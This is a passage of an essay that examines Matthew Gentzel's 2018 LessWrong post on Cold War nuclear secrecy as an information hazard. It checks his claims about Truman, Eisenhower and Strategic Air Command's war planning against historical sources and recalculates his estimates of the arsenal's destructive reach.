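# Gentzel's "Lessons from the Cold War on Information Hazards": the argument and the history behind it

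## What the post argues

Matthew Gentzel's *Lessons from the Cold War on Information Hazards* (2018) is a short essay arguing that nuclear secrecy harmed the government that practised it. It covers the United States from 1945 to about 1960, when the country's arsenal grew from a handful of atomic bombs to many thousands and officials treated almost everything about those weapons as secret. Gentzel argues that, as a result, leaders made decisions without basic facts, war planners worked without critics, and bad plans lasted. He draws some advice from this history for any group that handles dangerous knowledge.

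Gentzel now works on nuclear weapons policy at Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, where he investigates grants and helps manage a fund for the field. He was previously a policy researcher with OpenAI, an analyst at the US Department of Defense and a research director at the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, according to Longview's staff page *Matthew Gentzel*.

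Gentzel published the essay on 24 February 2018 on LessWrong, a forum with a strong interest in reasoning and in risks from new technology. The date comes from LessWrong's tag page *Information Hazards*. Some readers know the essay through the Effective Altruism Forum, a related site where at least two reading lists recommend it. But that forum's topic page, *Information hazard*, lists dozens of posts and Gentzel's is not among them, so it is safer to call the essay a LessWrong post.

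### Three terms

The term "information hazard" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Information Hazards* (2011) defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. One example is the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, which vaccine researchers want but which could also help someone make the virus. A false rumour is not an information hazard in Bostrom's sense, even if it gets people killed.

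Compartmentalization means dividing secret information so that each person or office sees only part of it. In a missile programme, for example, the engineers who design the fuel pump see drawings of the pump but not of the warhead, so a spy among them could reveal only the pump's design.

Under the "need to know" rule, a person with a security clearance receives a secret only if their task requires it. A translator with the highest clearance still does not get the list of bomber targets, because translating a telegram doesn't require it. Gentzel never uses the phrase, but his complaint can be put in its terms, since a president who must decide how many bombs to build surely needs to know how many there are.

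### From danger to error

Gentzel argues that nuclear weapons were so powerful that secrecy and taboo grew up around them, which kept facts from reaching leaders and criticism from reaching planners. As a result, each office involved had "a great deal of autonomy", and mistakes survived that Gentzel thinks would have been impossible with more feedback. He presents this as a story rather than as numbered steps, but most of the episodes have a fairly clear role in the argument.

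| Step in the argument | Episode that Gentzel offers for it |
|---|---|
| Danger produces secrecy and taboo | President Truman came to see the bomb as a terror weapon of last resort and generally avoided discussing its use |
| Leaders lack facts | Truman and his top officials did not know the size of the growing stockpile; only the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the weapons in 1947, did |
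| Planners lack criticism | Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the Air Force's long-range nuclear bombers, kept its intelligence abilities to itself and could brush off analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute |
| Offices gain autonomy | Curtis LeMay, SAC's commander, planned increasingly for using nuclear weapons first, although President Eisenhower opposed first use |
| Errors survive | The arsenal outgrew Eisenhower's own strategy, and planners ignored many known effects of the weapons and had no war objectives to plan toward |

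Gentzel did no archival work for the essay. Nine of its sixteen footnotes cite one book, *Danger and Survival* (1988) by McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson. Two more cite a 1983 article by the historian David Alan Rosenberg. So the essay's account of most of the episodes is about as reliable as Bundy's book and Gentzel's reading of it.

Gentzel made his own estimate of how much land the arsenal could have damaged. He took from Bundy a figure of 18,000 weapons by 1960, with up to 27,000 megatons of explosive power (a megaton equals a million tons of TNT), which averages 1.5 megatons a weapon. He then looked up the reach of a 1.5-megaton airburst on NUKEMAP, the historian Alex Wellerstein's online calculator, and compared the total with the land areas of the target countries. He found that the arsenal could have scorched more than half of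 the Soviet wilderness, or broken windows across more than 90% of the Soviet Union, China and North Korea. The window figure is easy to check, since those three countries covered about 32 million square kilometres and each weapon would therefore have to break glass over roughly 1,600 square kilometres, a circle some 23 kilometres in radius.

Gentzel concedes that the real maximum would be lower because the warheads varied in size. (The area a blast damages grows more slowly than its explosive power, so equal warheads cover the most ground.) The calculation also assumes that every weapon arrives and that hardly any of the circles overlap. It conveys the scale well enough, but it is not evidence about whether secrecy was the reason for that scale.

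Gentzel says LeMay's plans assumed that the United States would fire nearly all its weapons in a preemptive strike, meaning an attack launched in the belief that the enemy is about to attack, because American bombers were vulnerable on open runways. He uses this to answer the obvious objection that a country that might be struck first needs many spare weapons, since on his account the extra weapons were not a reserve.

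### Spies, and another way to divide secrets

Gentzel sees reasons for the secrecy. The United States was an open society, and Soviet spies could probably penetrate it more easily than American spies could penetrate the Soviet Union. Leaks could have helped Moscow, or created public pressure that forced a president into unwise moves. He calls compartmentalization "a great way" to keep spies from leaking a decisive amount of information.

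Gentzel objects to withholding classified facts from a government's highest decision-makers. The government cannot base its decisions on facts they don't have, so it gets no use out of information it has paid for. He writes that if officials do not trust a senior planner with the information the planning requires, that person should never have been a planner.

If good planning takes more people than anyone can safely trust with everything, Gentzel would divide the work by small objectives and have people build models from which others can derive plans. He gives no example, but one small team might work out what share of bombers would get through Soviet air defences, while another works out what a given bomb does to a given kind of factory. A planner would then combine their results without seeing the raw intelligence behind either, and a spy on one team would learn only one input. In the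 Cold War arrangement Gentzel describes, the military services and agencies instead kept information from one another. Each service did the whole job itself, often with inexperienced people, and no outsider checked the result.

Dividing the work by objectives is an attractive idea, but Gentzel gives it only one sentence. It also requires someone to set the objectives first, and he reports that the planners of the 1950s had none.

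He illustrates the disunity with a joke from the defence world about four agencies and the Russians. The Air Force says the Russians are here, the Defense Intelligence Agency says they are on the way, the CIA says they are trying but won't make it, and the State Department's intelligence office says they aren't even trying. The joke doesn't quite fit his point, because four offices could read identical reports and still disagree like this because of their different habits or budgets, and more sharing would not obviously help.

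### The two recommendations

Gentzel's first piece of advice, which he calls extremely important, is to "press" good ideas inside one's "secure community" so that the group makes better decisions. He reasons that ideas nobody can criticise are likely to be poor. When discussing a danger publicly would be risky, he says the trusted group should still discuss it, to work out how real it is and plan against it. His example is the risk of spreading the knowledge that some bioweapon may have become easier to manufacture.

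The other recommendation is that "the bounds of secrecy should be well defined." Blanket secrecy stops useful information along with harmful information, so clear limits can lower the total risk. Gentzel adds that groups abuse secrecy to gain an edge over rivals, raise their status or hide corruption, and that more open cultures can therefore sometimes do better than secretive ones. This point about abuse is a reason for less secrecy, which goes further than the recommendation, since even extensive secrecy can have clear limits.

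Gentzel gives little detail on either recommendation. He does not say how large a secure community should be, who admits people to it, or who decides what stays secret. The first recommendation, that individuals speak up, also does not fit the history well. The RAND analysts in his story had already reached a critical conclusion, and the trouble was that SAC could ignore them.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

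The essay makes three claims that read as a single argument, but a reader could accept any one of them and reject the others.

Gentzel argues that secrecy caused the errors, and he supports this with a plausible mechanism and a set of episodes that fit it. He does not compare secret decisions with open ones or look closely at other causes, though his own account includes two. The first is taboo. Truman "generally avoided discussion" of using the bomb, and changing the classification rules would not help a president who does not ask. The second is the vulnerability of bombers on open runways. A commander who expects to lose them on the ground has a reason to strike first even when information is shared freely. The best evidence for Gentzel's claim would be a case in which someone with authority asked for a fact and a secrecy rule prevented an answer.

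**More internal communication would have prevented them.** This does not follow from the claim about causes, since something else might have produced the same errors. In a reply under the post, Gentzel made a more modest claim than in the essay: if the highest levels of government had known SAC's plans well when SAC first made them, better ideas would likely have replaced them sooner. That may be right, but the essay also includes a case where the information reached the top and a gap remained. Gentzel reports that Eisenhower learned that SAC's plans were excessive, even for a strategy of counterforce (targeting the enemy's forces rather than its cities), but then commissioned no study of the lasting environmental effects of using so many weapons. A related difficulty, raised in another comment, is that a body like the US government might find it very hard to change even if some people inside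 it knew that better communication would work.

**The lesson carries over to other hazards.** Gentzel addresses "states and research organizations" in general, but draws on one government and one technology. The point about criticism probably applies elsewhere, since a plan that few people see will get few corrections whatever its subject. But the risk of showing a plan to more people depends on the information in it. Truman didn't know how many bombs there were, and that number wouldn't have enabled anyone to build one. In Gentzel's bioweapon example, the sensitive information is much closer to a recipe. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, argue that biological information, more than biological material, is increasingly the main security concern, and that existing security approaches in biology are poorly suited to managing it. Their cases include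 research on mousepox and on the H5N1 influenza virus. Nonlinear's *We Summarized the Top Info Hazard Articles* (2021), a digest by an organisation that helps to start new charities, includes the point that biological weapons can proliferate much faster than nuclear ones, which makes biology more sensitive to leaks. If so, a secure community in biology has to be more restricted than one of nuclear planners, and it will hear fewer objections.

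Gentzel does not mention artificial intelligence, but his readers connected the post to it. Nonlinear, for example, recommended its digest to people working on "biorisk or AI safety".

### Reception

The post drew a modest and friendly response on LessWrong, with 47 points and ten comments. The comments are more about wording and further reading than about whether the history is right. One reader found some phrasings confusing and asked whether "lack of idea spread" just meant a lack of shared information. Gentzel answered that it mostly did, but he also meant that different bureaucracies had different ideas of how to use nuclear weapons in a war.

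LessWrong's members later held a retrospective vote on the best posts of 2018. One member wrote that a key question for catastrophic risk is how well governments and large institutions aggregate information and handle dangerous technologies, and that they had referred to Gentzel's post a few times in trying to answer it. Another said the post had played a role in their thinking about secrecy and confidentiality. But according to LessWrong's *2018 Review: Voting Results!* (2020), 59 people voted on 75 posts, and Gentzel's did not make the overall top fifteen or the separate list of top posts not about AI.

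Nonlinear was even less enthusiastic. It gave the post a priority of 3 on its reading list, where the top entries got 10, and commented that the post supports a thoughtful approach to secrecy with a historical example but offers few new insights. (A passage on the same subject in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* also got a 3.) Corey Wood, the intern who did the research, classified the post as a cautionary tale and copied two sentences as its lessons, one on how ideas get worse when nobody can criticise them and one on the value of drawing the limits of secrecy well. The summary omits the advice to keep pressing ideas inside a secure community.

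## What Truman and Eisenhower knew and asked

Gentzel begins his argument with what Truman and Eisenhower knew and asked about the weapons. Most of his claims about them are partly right. But in several of these episodes, the president did not want to take up the question, and nobody was keeping a fact from him.

### The blank in the report

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over the bombs in January 1947, and on 3 April its five commissioners went to the White House to report on what they had found. *Atomic Shield* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972), the AEC's official history, describes the meeting. The chairman, David Lilienthal, suggested that Truman read a short report, which called the supply of atomic bombs "very small" and had a blank where the number should have been. When Truman reached the blank, Lilienthal said the number aloud, and Truman was visibly shocked. He then read that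 none of the bombs was assembled, that the civilian teams who used to assemble them had broken up, and that the military had not finished training replacements.

The number was probably seven. Hewlett and Duncan had seen all the evidence, but classification still kept such figures out of their book 25 years later.

Gentzel is right that Truman once didn't know the number, but the dates don't fit his version. The AEC can have known more than the president for three months at most, since the Army ran the programme before January 1947. The commissioners also told Truman that they had spent those months piecing the facts together themselves. Nothing in the account suggests that Truman had asked for the number earlier and been refused.

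The secrecy did affect what people wrote down. A week before the meeting, the commissioners had approved a directive for Truman to sign, with blanks in place of the kilograms of bomb material that could go to other uses. It called for him to continue "the current production program" without describing it. The law required the president to set production at least once a year, so he needed the figures, and Lilienthal supplied them orally on 16 April. Truman then asked Lilienthal to keep the signed paper at the AEC, with the numbers added in ink, because it was too sensitive even for White House files. This was a poor way to run an office, because although Truman had the figures, his staff could not look them up or notice mistakes in them.

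He also kept getting news. In April 1948 he approved a plan to continue production at roughly the 1947 level. The following month the commissioners told him that three test explosions in the Pacific had shown that new designs worked, and that the stockpile would hold more bombs and more powerful ones. According to Alex Wellerstein (2025), who draws on Lilienthal's diary, Truman rubbed the back of his neck and remarked that this was "enough to wipe out a good part of the world." Gentzel's claim that Truman remained unaware of the stockpile "as it grew" is therefore wrong for the period when it began to grow quickly.

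The claim holds up better for officials below the president. Senator Brien McMahon was the principal author of the 1946 law that created the AEC, and he had sat on the congressional committee overseeing it from the start. In a January 1949 speech, which the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* reproduces in part, he said he had just become the committee's chairman and still did not know whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. He could hardly judge whether the AEC was building too few or too many. But he also said that high-ranking military men did know the number, so by then the AEC was not alone in knowing it.

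George Kennan is a less clear case. He headed the State Department's policy planning staff in 1949, when the government was deciding whether to develop the hydrogen bomb, and was the secretary of state's senior adviser on the policy side of the decision. McGeorge Bundy, whose later book is Gentzel's main source, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that Kennan never knew how many atomic bombs the country had and never asked. Officials may have learned from the secrecy not to ask, which would support Gentzel's argument, but this is harder to show than a refusal to tell them would be.

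### A president who avoided the subject

In 1943 the United States and Britain agreed that neither would use atomic bombs without the other's consent, as David Alan Rosenberg recounts in the Naval Historical Center's *More Bang for the Buck* (1994). In 1947 Truman believed that the agreement had ended with the war, and at the same 16 April meeting Lilienthal tried and failed to correct him. According to Lilienthal's own record of the meeting, *Memorandum by the Chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, he explained "as tactfully as I could" that there was such an agreement and that it covered the use of the bomb in war. Truman and the others dropped the subject, although Britain had at least a claim to a veto over American use of the bomb until the two governments cancelled the arrangement in January 1948. Wartime secrecy may explain why Truman was hazy about the agreement,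 but by then Lilienthal was there to inform him.

In May 1948, almost three years after Hiroshima, the secretary of the Army, Kenneth Royall, wrote to the National Security Council, the president's committee for defence and foreign policy. According to Wellerstein, Royall pointed out that the military was planning on the assumption that it would use atomic bombs in the next war, but nobody had confirmed this as policy. Nor had anyone settled who would give the order, in what circumstances, or against what targets. Royall thought the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, might give it themselves. Wellerstein thinks these questions were still open because Truman didn't want to think about using the bomb again.

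That reluctance went back to 1945. Wellerstein's documents for *The Most Awful Responsibility*, the book his account comes from, include a memo of 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, reported in the memo that another bomb would soon be ready. The Army's chief of staff wrote on the memo that nobody was to drop the bomb on Japan without the president's express authority. The same day, Truman told his cabinet that he had stopped the atomic bombing because the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible.

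In 1948 the question became urgent in a dispute over "custody", the physical possession of the bombs. Hewlett and Duncan report that the military's representatives wanted custody because they believed a single command must control the weapon in an emergency, and the men who would use it must have handled it. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, answered that bomb design was changing so quickly that scientists would have to keep taking the weapons back. Recent tests had made almost every component in the stockpile obsolete. Lilienthal told the secretary of defense, James Forrestal, that a message from the president could reach the weapons base in New Mexico within thirty minutes. Royall, who was present, did not seem to know that this emergency procedure existed. He was a senior official arguing for a change, apparently without knowing how the current system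 worked, which is what Gentzel complains of.

The two sides met Truman on 21 July, a few weeks into the Soviet blockade of Berlin. Forrestal's deputy began reading a long letter aloud, and Truman snapped that he could read. The secretary of the Air Force compared military custody to sending salesmen out with a product to hear customers' complaints. Truman replied that the bomb "isn't a military weapon", because it killed women, children and unarmed people. Two days later he told his cabinet that civilians would keep the bombs. Wellerstein takes this account of the meeting from the diary of Lilienthal, who was arguing for the winning side and plainly enjoyed winning, so the military men may have been less foolish than the diary makes them look. Truman announced his decision publicly, so that part is not in doubt.

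In this case the president's discomfort with the subject restrained the military. Truman refused to give up custody of atomic weapons, even though there was a crisis and all the service secretaries and the Joint Chiefs wanted it. In September the National Security Council answered Royall with NSC-30, a paper that left the decision to use the weapons to the president alone. A fuller discussion might not have produced tighter control. According to Rosenberg, the council had first meant to address when and how the country might use the bomb, but ended up endorsing an Air Force paper that argued against limiting the military's options.

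In another respect, NSC-30 supports Gentzel's argument. It instructed the military to be ready to use atomic weapons and to plan accordingly, but gave no guidance on what the plans should contain. That spring Truman had rejected the Joint Chiefs' first atomic war plan and ordered one without atomic weapons, but Forrestal later reversed the order. A week after losing the argument over custody, Forrestal complained that he couldn't do his job without knowing whether the United States would use the bomb, and suggested two studies, one assuming it would and one assuming it would not.

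Truman kept control of the bombs and of the order to use them, and left the planning to the planners. Gentzel is right that avoidance at the top gave them autonomy. But the avoidance came from Truman himself, and better distribution of secret information would not have ended it.

### Readiness and arms control

Gentzel writes that the weapons "were made ready for use again in 1947", after negotiations with the Soviet Union had failed, but it would be fairer to say that repairs began in 1947 and produced a usable force in 1948. In April 1947 no weapons were ready. The AEC started repairs, with double shifts on a new components plant and top priority for Los Alamos. By May 1948 visitors to the base in New Mexico could watch military personnel assembling weapons, though Rosenberg counts only 35 bombers modified to carry them that spring.

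He also says that for ten years after 1947 there were no arms control talks beyond propaganda. Earlier talks had begun well, with a unanimous vote by the United Nations General Assembly in January 1946 to set up an atomic energy commission, according to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*. The American proposal to the commission, usually called the Baruch Plan after the delegate who presented it, would have put dangerous atomic work under an international authority with its own inspectors. The Soviet Union would not accept it, and discussions continued through much of 1947 without result.

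Gentzel adds that high officials considered few other routes to arms control because Stalin would not allow inspections. The decision to develop the hydrogen bomb is a better example of this than any in his essay. According to Bundy's 1982 essay in The New York Review of Books, the AEC's scientific advisers met in October 1949 to consider the weapon, which could be up to a thousand times more destructive than the Hiroshima bomb. They unanimously hoped that the country could avoid developing it. Two of them, the physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, also proposed inviting other nations to join a pledge not to build one.

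The proposal needed no inspectors inside the Soviet Union. Nobody could be sure a hydrogen bomb would work without testing it, and other countries could probably detect a test from outside, as the United States had just detected the first Soviet atomic explosion. As far as Bundy could discover, nobody put the idea to Truman, and nobody asked Fermi or Rabi to develop it. The advisers had accepted an order of complete secrecy and did not lobby, while McMahon and other supporters of the bomb lobbied hard inside the government. Truman wanted to decide before a public debate could start. On 31 January 1950 he met his three-man committee for seven minutes, asked whether the Russians could build the weapon, heard that they could, and ordered work to proceed.

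Even here, Bundy thinks fear of the Soviet Union mattered more than secrecy. He also thinks that Truman chose correctly between the options in front of him and that Stalin might well have refused a test ban. Still, someone in the government had written down an idea that addressed Truman's main worry, and it never reached him. This is the one episode from the Truman years that shows the mechanism Gentzel describes at work, and what Truman lacked was an idea rather than a number.

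The mid-1950s fit the ten-year claim poorly. From 1954 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada negotiated on disarmament in a UN subcommittee in London, and in May 1955 the Soviet delegation accepted much of the Western position on troop limits. In July Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which each side could photograph the other's territory from the air. Neither initiative led to an agreement, and both governments were certainly playing to an audience, but the Soviet concessions of May went further than propaganda required. By 1958 an Ad Hoc Working Group had studied, for Eisenhower's science adviser James Killian, whether it was technically feasible to monitor a halt to nuclear tests, which was the kind of analysis Fermi and Rabi's proposal had needed in 1949.

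### Eisenhower on first use

Gentzel writes that Eisenhower opposed first use while bomber commanders planned for it. The administration's written policy does not support this contrast. Under NSC 162/2, its basic security policy of October 1953, the United States would consider nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions" in a war, with no condition that the enemy use them first.

Rosenberg's account in the Naval Historical Center volume makes it hard to blame this on poor communication. In October 1953 Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, asked for a clearer rule. He proposed targeting first the forces actually attacking the United States or its allies, then whatever supported them, and reserving unrestricted atomic attack for retaliation against the same kind of attack on the West. Radford was offering Eisenhower a policy of graduated use, but Eisenhower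 was satisfied with the existing wording.

Later decisions followed the same approach. In 1956 the secretary of defense ruled, apparently with Eisenhower's agreement, that in a general war American forces would use atomic weapons from the start, however the war began. NATO adopted similar plans for responding to a Soviet attack in Europe. Eisenhower also gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in emergencies, beginning with air defence in 1956. Rosenberg gives three reasons for Eisenhower's refusal to set limits: he wanted the Soviet leaders to have no doubt about the American response, he thought that making war more terrible made it less likely, and visible restraint would have helped Democrats who accused him of weakness.

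Gentzel could defend a narrower claim. Eisenhower rejected preventive war, an unprovoked attack to stop a rival from growing stronger, and he may have been much more cautious in a real crisis than he was in his policy papers. Rosenberg allows that Eisenhower may have hoped to control how the plans were carried out if war came without a surprise attack. But a president can rule out preventive war and still intend to answer an invasion by Soviet tanks with nuclear weapons, which is first use. Commanders who planned for that were following Eisenhower's policy.

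### Studies of fallout and war damage

Gentzel complains that Eisenhower commissioned no study of lasting environmental effects. This seems literally true, but the government studied related questions at length.

| Study | Who ordered it | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Special evaluation, 1953 | The National Security Council, the day before Eisenhower took office | Direct damage the Soviet Union could do to the United States up to mid-1955 |
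| Project Sunshine, from 1953 | The AEC, working with RAND | How radioactive strontium from nuclear explosions spreads around the world and reaches human bone through food |
| Net evaluations, yearly in the later 1950s | Eisenhower, by directive | Direct damage the Soviet Union could do to the continental United States |
| Hickey study, 1958–60 | Eisenhower | The smallest force that would deter an attack, and which kinds of target deterred best |

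Project Sunshine comes closest to the study Gentzel has in mind. It dealt with a lasting, worldwide effect, and some of its findings became public during the 1950s. But it was the AEC's project, not the president's, and it covered only one kind of harm. It did not set out to describe what the Air Force's actual war plan would do to forests, farmland or neighbouring countries.

Eisenhower took an interest in his administration's net evaluations. According to the National Security Council's record, he met the subcommittee and its staff after the 1957 briefing to discuss what kinds of attack future reports should assume. The Council's *1958 Report of the Net Evaluation Subcommittee* describes a hypothetical surprise Soviet attack in May 1961, in which 553 weapons explode on or near the United States. Fires burn 169,000 square miles, nearly 6% of the country. At its peak, lethal fallout covers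 half the country, and it lasts more than two years in small areas. Within a year, 50 million of 179 million Americans are dead. The American counterattack kills 114 million of the Soviet Union's 206 million people within six months.

A president who received this report every year was not shielded from information about the consequences of nuclear war. But the report's omissions do match Gentzel's complaint. Its summary sorts the damage to the United States under population, survival needs, communications and transport, industry, labour, finance and government, with no heading for land, farming or climate. Its authors expected the survivors eventually to regain their old standard of living. The directive for the series helps to explain the gap, because its question was about "direct injury upon the continental United States", which excluded the lasting effects of American bombs on other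 countries.

A broader study in 1958 might still have missed something important, since scientists did not seriously examine whether smoke from burning cities could cool the whole planet until the early 1980s. But it could have looked at fallout over farmland and over allied countries downwind, which would have helped anyone deciding how many weapons to aim at one target.

Few people were in a position to suggest it. The historian William Burr told the Center for Public Integrity that after press leaks about one of these briefings, only eleven people attended the next year's. Eisenhower still received the findings, but the secrecy probably kept them from most of the specialists who could have told him what else to ask.

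## How war planners escaped criticism

Gentzel's main example of a group that planned without critics is Strategic Air Command (SAC). SAC wrote its extravagant plans in great secrecy, but a surprising number of outsiders saw enough of them to object.

### From target list to stockpile

In the 1950s the Joint Chiefs of Staff approved broad categories of target, and SAC turned them into plans. The Chiefs had begun with Soviet cities and industry, as Rosenberg recounts in the Naval Historical Center volume. In 1949 they added refineries, power plants and other targets whose loss would slow an invasion of Western Europe. In August 1950 they gave top priority to anything that could deliver an atomic bomb. This made any airfield that might hold a bomber a potential target, and by 1955 planners had listed about 960.

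Strategic Air Command's *Atomic Weapons Requirements Study for 1959* (1956) shows how such lists became demands for weapons. SAC's staff wanted to hit 3,400 aim points. They could not yet program attacks on 1,055 of these, because some were targets they expected intelligence to find by 1959 and others were real sites that nobody had precisely located. According to the National Security Archive, which published the study in 2015, the lists included more than 1,100 airfields and 1,200 cities. The Moscow list had about 180 installations, among them a penicillin factory, and every listed city had targets labelled "population".

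For targets connected with air power, the staff then required a 90% chance of collapsing every building above ground, as well as craters in the runways. That called for bombs of 1.7 to 9 megatons, exploded at ground level where possible. They also allowed for bombers that turned back or got shot down, and for bombs that missed or failed.

Censors have removed the actual allowances, but a made-up example shows their effect. If each bomb has a 60% chance of arriving and working, two bombs give an 84% chance that at least one will, and four give a 97% chance. Raising the required assurance from 84% to 97% therefore doubles the number of bombs for that target.

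SAC produced only 22 copies of the study, which fits Gentzel's account. But the Joint Chiefs had ordered it, and SAC's staff had reviewed it in conferences with the other commands. The representatives agreed that two commands should sometimes attack the same airfield, in case one of them failed, so this duplication was deliberate, whereas Gentzel blames duplication on poor communication. Talking to the other commands also made the target list longer, because some low-priority targets got weapons only at another command's request.

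Better intelligence had a similar effect, since it revealed more targets. Like SAC, the Army also wanted more weapons. In 1956–57, its leaders were considering a total requirement of 151,000, including 104,000 for the battlefield.

### The size of the arsenal

Gentzel's count of weapons is about right, but his figure for their explosive power is too high. The Department of Energy's declassified table lists 1,169 weapons in 1953 and 18,638 in 1960. The 1960 weapons had a total yield of 20,491 megatons, about three-quarters of the 27,000 that Gentzel gives as a possible maximum. The total yield fell to 10,948 megatons in 1961, although the number of weapons rose to 22,229.

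This matters for his estimate that the arsenal could have scorched more than half of the Soviet wilderness. To burn half the country, each of the 18,000 weapons in his estimate would have to burn about 620 square kilometres, a circle 14 kilometres in radius.

That radius is generous but possible. Burr (2004), in *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms*, reports an estimate by Lynn Eden, a historian of nuclear planning, that a 300-kiloton bomb over the Pentagon would set 40 to 65 square miles (about 104 to 168 square kilometres) on fire. In clear air, heat falls with the square of the distance, so the burnt area grows roughly in proportion to the explosive power. A 1.5-megaton bomb is five times as powerful, so it would burn about 520 to 840 square kilometres, a radius of 13 to 16 kilometres, though haze would reduce this. A RAND team in 1952 was more cautious and expected a five-megaton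 bomb to cause a firestorm out to four miles (6.4 kilometres).

If the burnt area depends mainly on total megatons, Gentzel's figure is easy to correct, and his method is easy to apply to the first unified American war plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP) of December 1960.

| | Weapons | Megatons | Average yield | Share of Soviet territory burnt, with no overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
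| Gentzel's figures | 18,000 | 27,000 | 1.5 megatons | 50% |
| Declassified stockpile, 1960 | 18,638 | 20,491 | 1.1 megatons | 38% |
| Full strike under the first SIOP | 3,267 | 7,800 | 2.4 megatons | 14% |

The window-breaking estimate falls less, because blast radius grows only with the cube root of explosive power. The 23-kilometre radius that Gentzel needs for each weapon shrinks to a little over 20 kilometres, and the share of the Soviet Union, China and North Korea with broken windows drops from 90% to about 76%.

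Even 14% is much too high for the SIOP, since the planners aimed those 3,267 weapons at only 1,060 points. If all the weapons aimed at a point burned the same circle, the total burned area would be about a million square kilometres, or a twentieth of the Soviet Union, but these were the places where people lived. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) also lists 104 million Chinese and 2.3 million Polish deaths, and Rosenberg gives an estimate of 285 million dead in the Soviet Union and China. Gentzel's wilderness comparison makes the arsenal vivid, but the death estimates better measure what the planners intended to do with it.

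The table also weakens his claim that LeMay's plans used nearly all the weapons. They may have used nearly all of SAC's own share, but the SIOP, which included the Navy's missile submarines and many forces overseas, used less than a fifth of the 1960 stockpile. Much of the rest was for other uses, such as air defence and battlefield combat, so SAC's secrecy can't explain the whole arsenal.

### The study that disappeared

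On 14 February 1957 Captain John Morse wrote to Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, about how the military planned for nuclear war. Gentzel cites this letter, though his footnote first calls its author "Moore". Morse was Strauss's special assistant and had earlier directed atomic planning in the air operations branch of the US European Command.

According to Burr, Morse warned that the side effects of megaton weapons might do at least as much damage as the effects planners were counting. He also described a Pentagon study that found smaller weapons would be enough if planners took every effect into account. Morse wrote that the Pentagon had "rigorously suppressed" the study and destroyed all copies.

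This is some of the best evidence for Gentzel's argument, but he cites the letter only for his general complaint about the planners. Planners did have some war objectives, contrary to one part of that complaint. The National Security Council approved them in 1948, 1954 and 1959. But the 1959 version called only for avoiding unnecessary destruction in countries outside the war, where feasible, and set no limit on the destruction of the enemy.

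The suppression also differs from compartmentalization, because somebody with access to the study presumably read it and disliked the conclusion. Secrecy would have made the study much easier to suppress, because nobody outside could ask where it had gone. Yet the criticism returned within months. In August 1957, Army and Navy planners presented the Joint Chiefs with Project Budapest, which argued that SAC was assigning more weapons to its targets than it needed.

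Fire is the clearest example of an effect that planners left out. By what Eden considers a very conservative estimate, mass fires double the damage from modern nuclear weapons. She traces the neglect to habits that Air Force analysts formed in the Second World War, when they learned to predict blast damage to buildings. Later tests reinforced these habits. Before a 1953 explosion in Nevada, the testers made a house highly fire-resistant so that they could measure the blast properly.

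Secrecy shielded this work from the public, but people inside the government kept raising the subject of fire. The RAND team that predicted firestorms in 1952 briefed officials as senior as Truman. In their 1956 study, SAC's staff dismissed heat and radiation as "relatively ineffective" compared with blast. In the 1980s the physicist Harold Brode developed a way to predict fire damage for the war planners. In the early 1990s Vice Admiral Michael Colley, the deputy director of the planning staff, cancelled further research, explaining that "fire is gravy". By then the planners had been hearing about fire for forty years, so a lack of information is a poor explanation for their indifference.

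The case of John Foster Dulles supports Gentzel better, because a secrecy rule did keep a senior official from a fact he badly needed, although only for a while. Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, had publicly announced massive retaliation, the policy of threatening a large nuclear response to Soviet aggression. In March 1957 he disputed a statement that megaton strikes on the Soviet Union would cause tremendous destruction. Gerard Smith, his special assistant for atomic energy, could not correct him on the spot because others in the room lacked clearance for atomic information. Smith had to wait until later to tell him that Soviet casualties would run to tens of millions.

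Smith had access to the plans and objected to them. In a top-secret memorandum after a briefing, he noted that the study under discussion assumed the destruction of targets throughout China, apparently because North Korea had attacked South Korea. He doubted that it was moral to retaliate in a way that would seriously harm countries outside the war. He added that officials used to hear that a "doctrine of restraint" governed the bombing plans, but he could see little sign of it.

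### Plans to strike first

SAC's 1956 study fits Gentzel's claim that LeMay planned a preemptive strike, but does not prove it. SAC's first task was to destroy Soviet air power, preferably on the ground, which works best before the bombers take off. The staff wrote that SAC kept no reserve weapons "purely as such", which supports Gentzel's point that its large number of weapons was not insurance against a Soviet first strike. When the staff worked out what they could do with a limited supply of weapons, they ignored possible losses at SAC's own bases.

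The planners said they ignored those losses because the Joint Chiefs would supply replacements. They also asked for a 60-megaton bomb, partly so that a much smaller force could still do great damage after a Soviet surprise attack, which shows they had at least considered being hit first.

The evidence from 1960 onwards is clearer. The first SIOP could be carried out in retaliation or "as a preemptive measure". Burr (2007), in *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill*, quotes the official history of the next version, which defines preemption as a response to "unequivocal strategic warning" of an attack on the United States or its allies. The preemptive option was compatible with Eisenhower's policy on first use, so it does not show that commanders were defying him.

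The American Prospect's *U.S. Military Plan Nuclear First Strike 1963* (1994) reproduces a record of a National Security Council meeting on 20 July 1961, at which the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the director of the CIA and others presented President Kennedy with plans for a surprise attack. Kennedy asked about timing and effects, then told everyone present to keep the meeting secret.

### The plan that frightened Eisenhower

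The history of the SIOP is the best available test of Gentzel's claim that SAC's plans would probably have changed sooner if top officials had known them well from the start.

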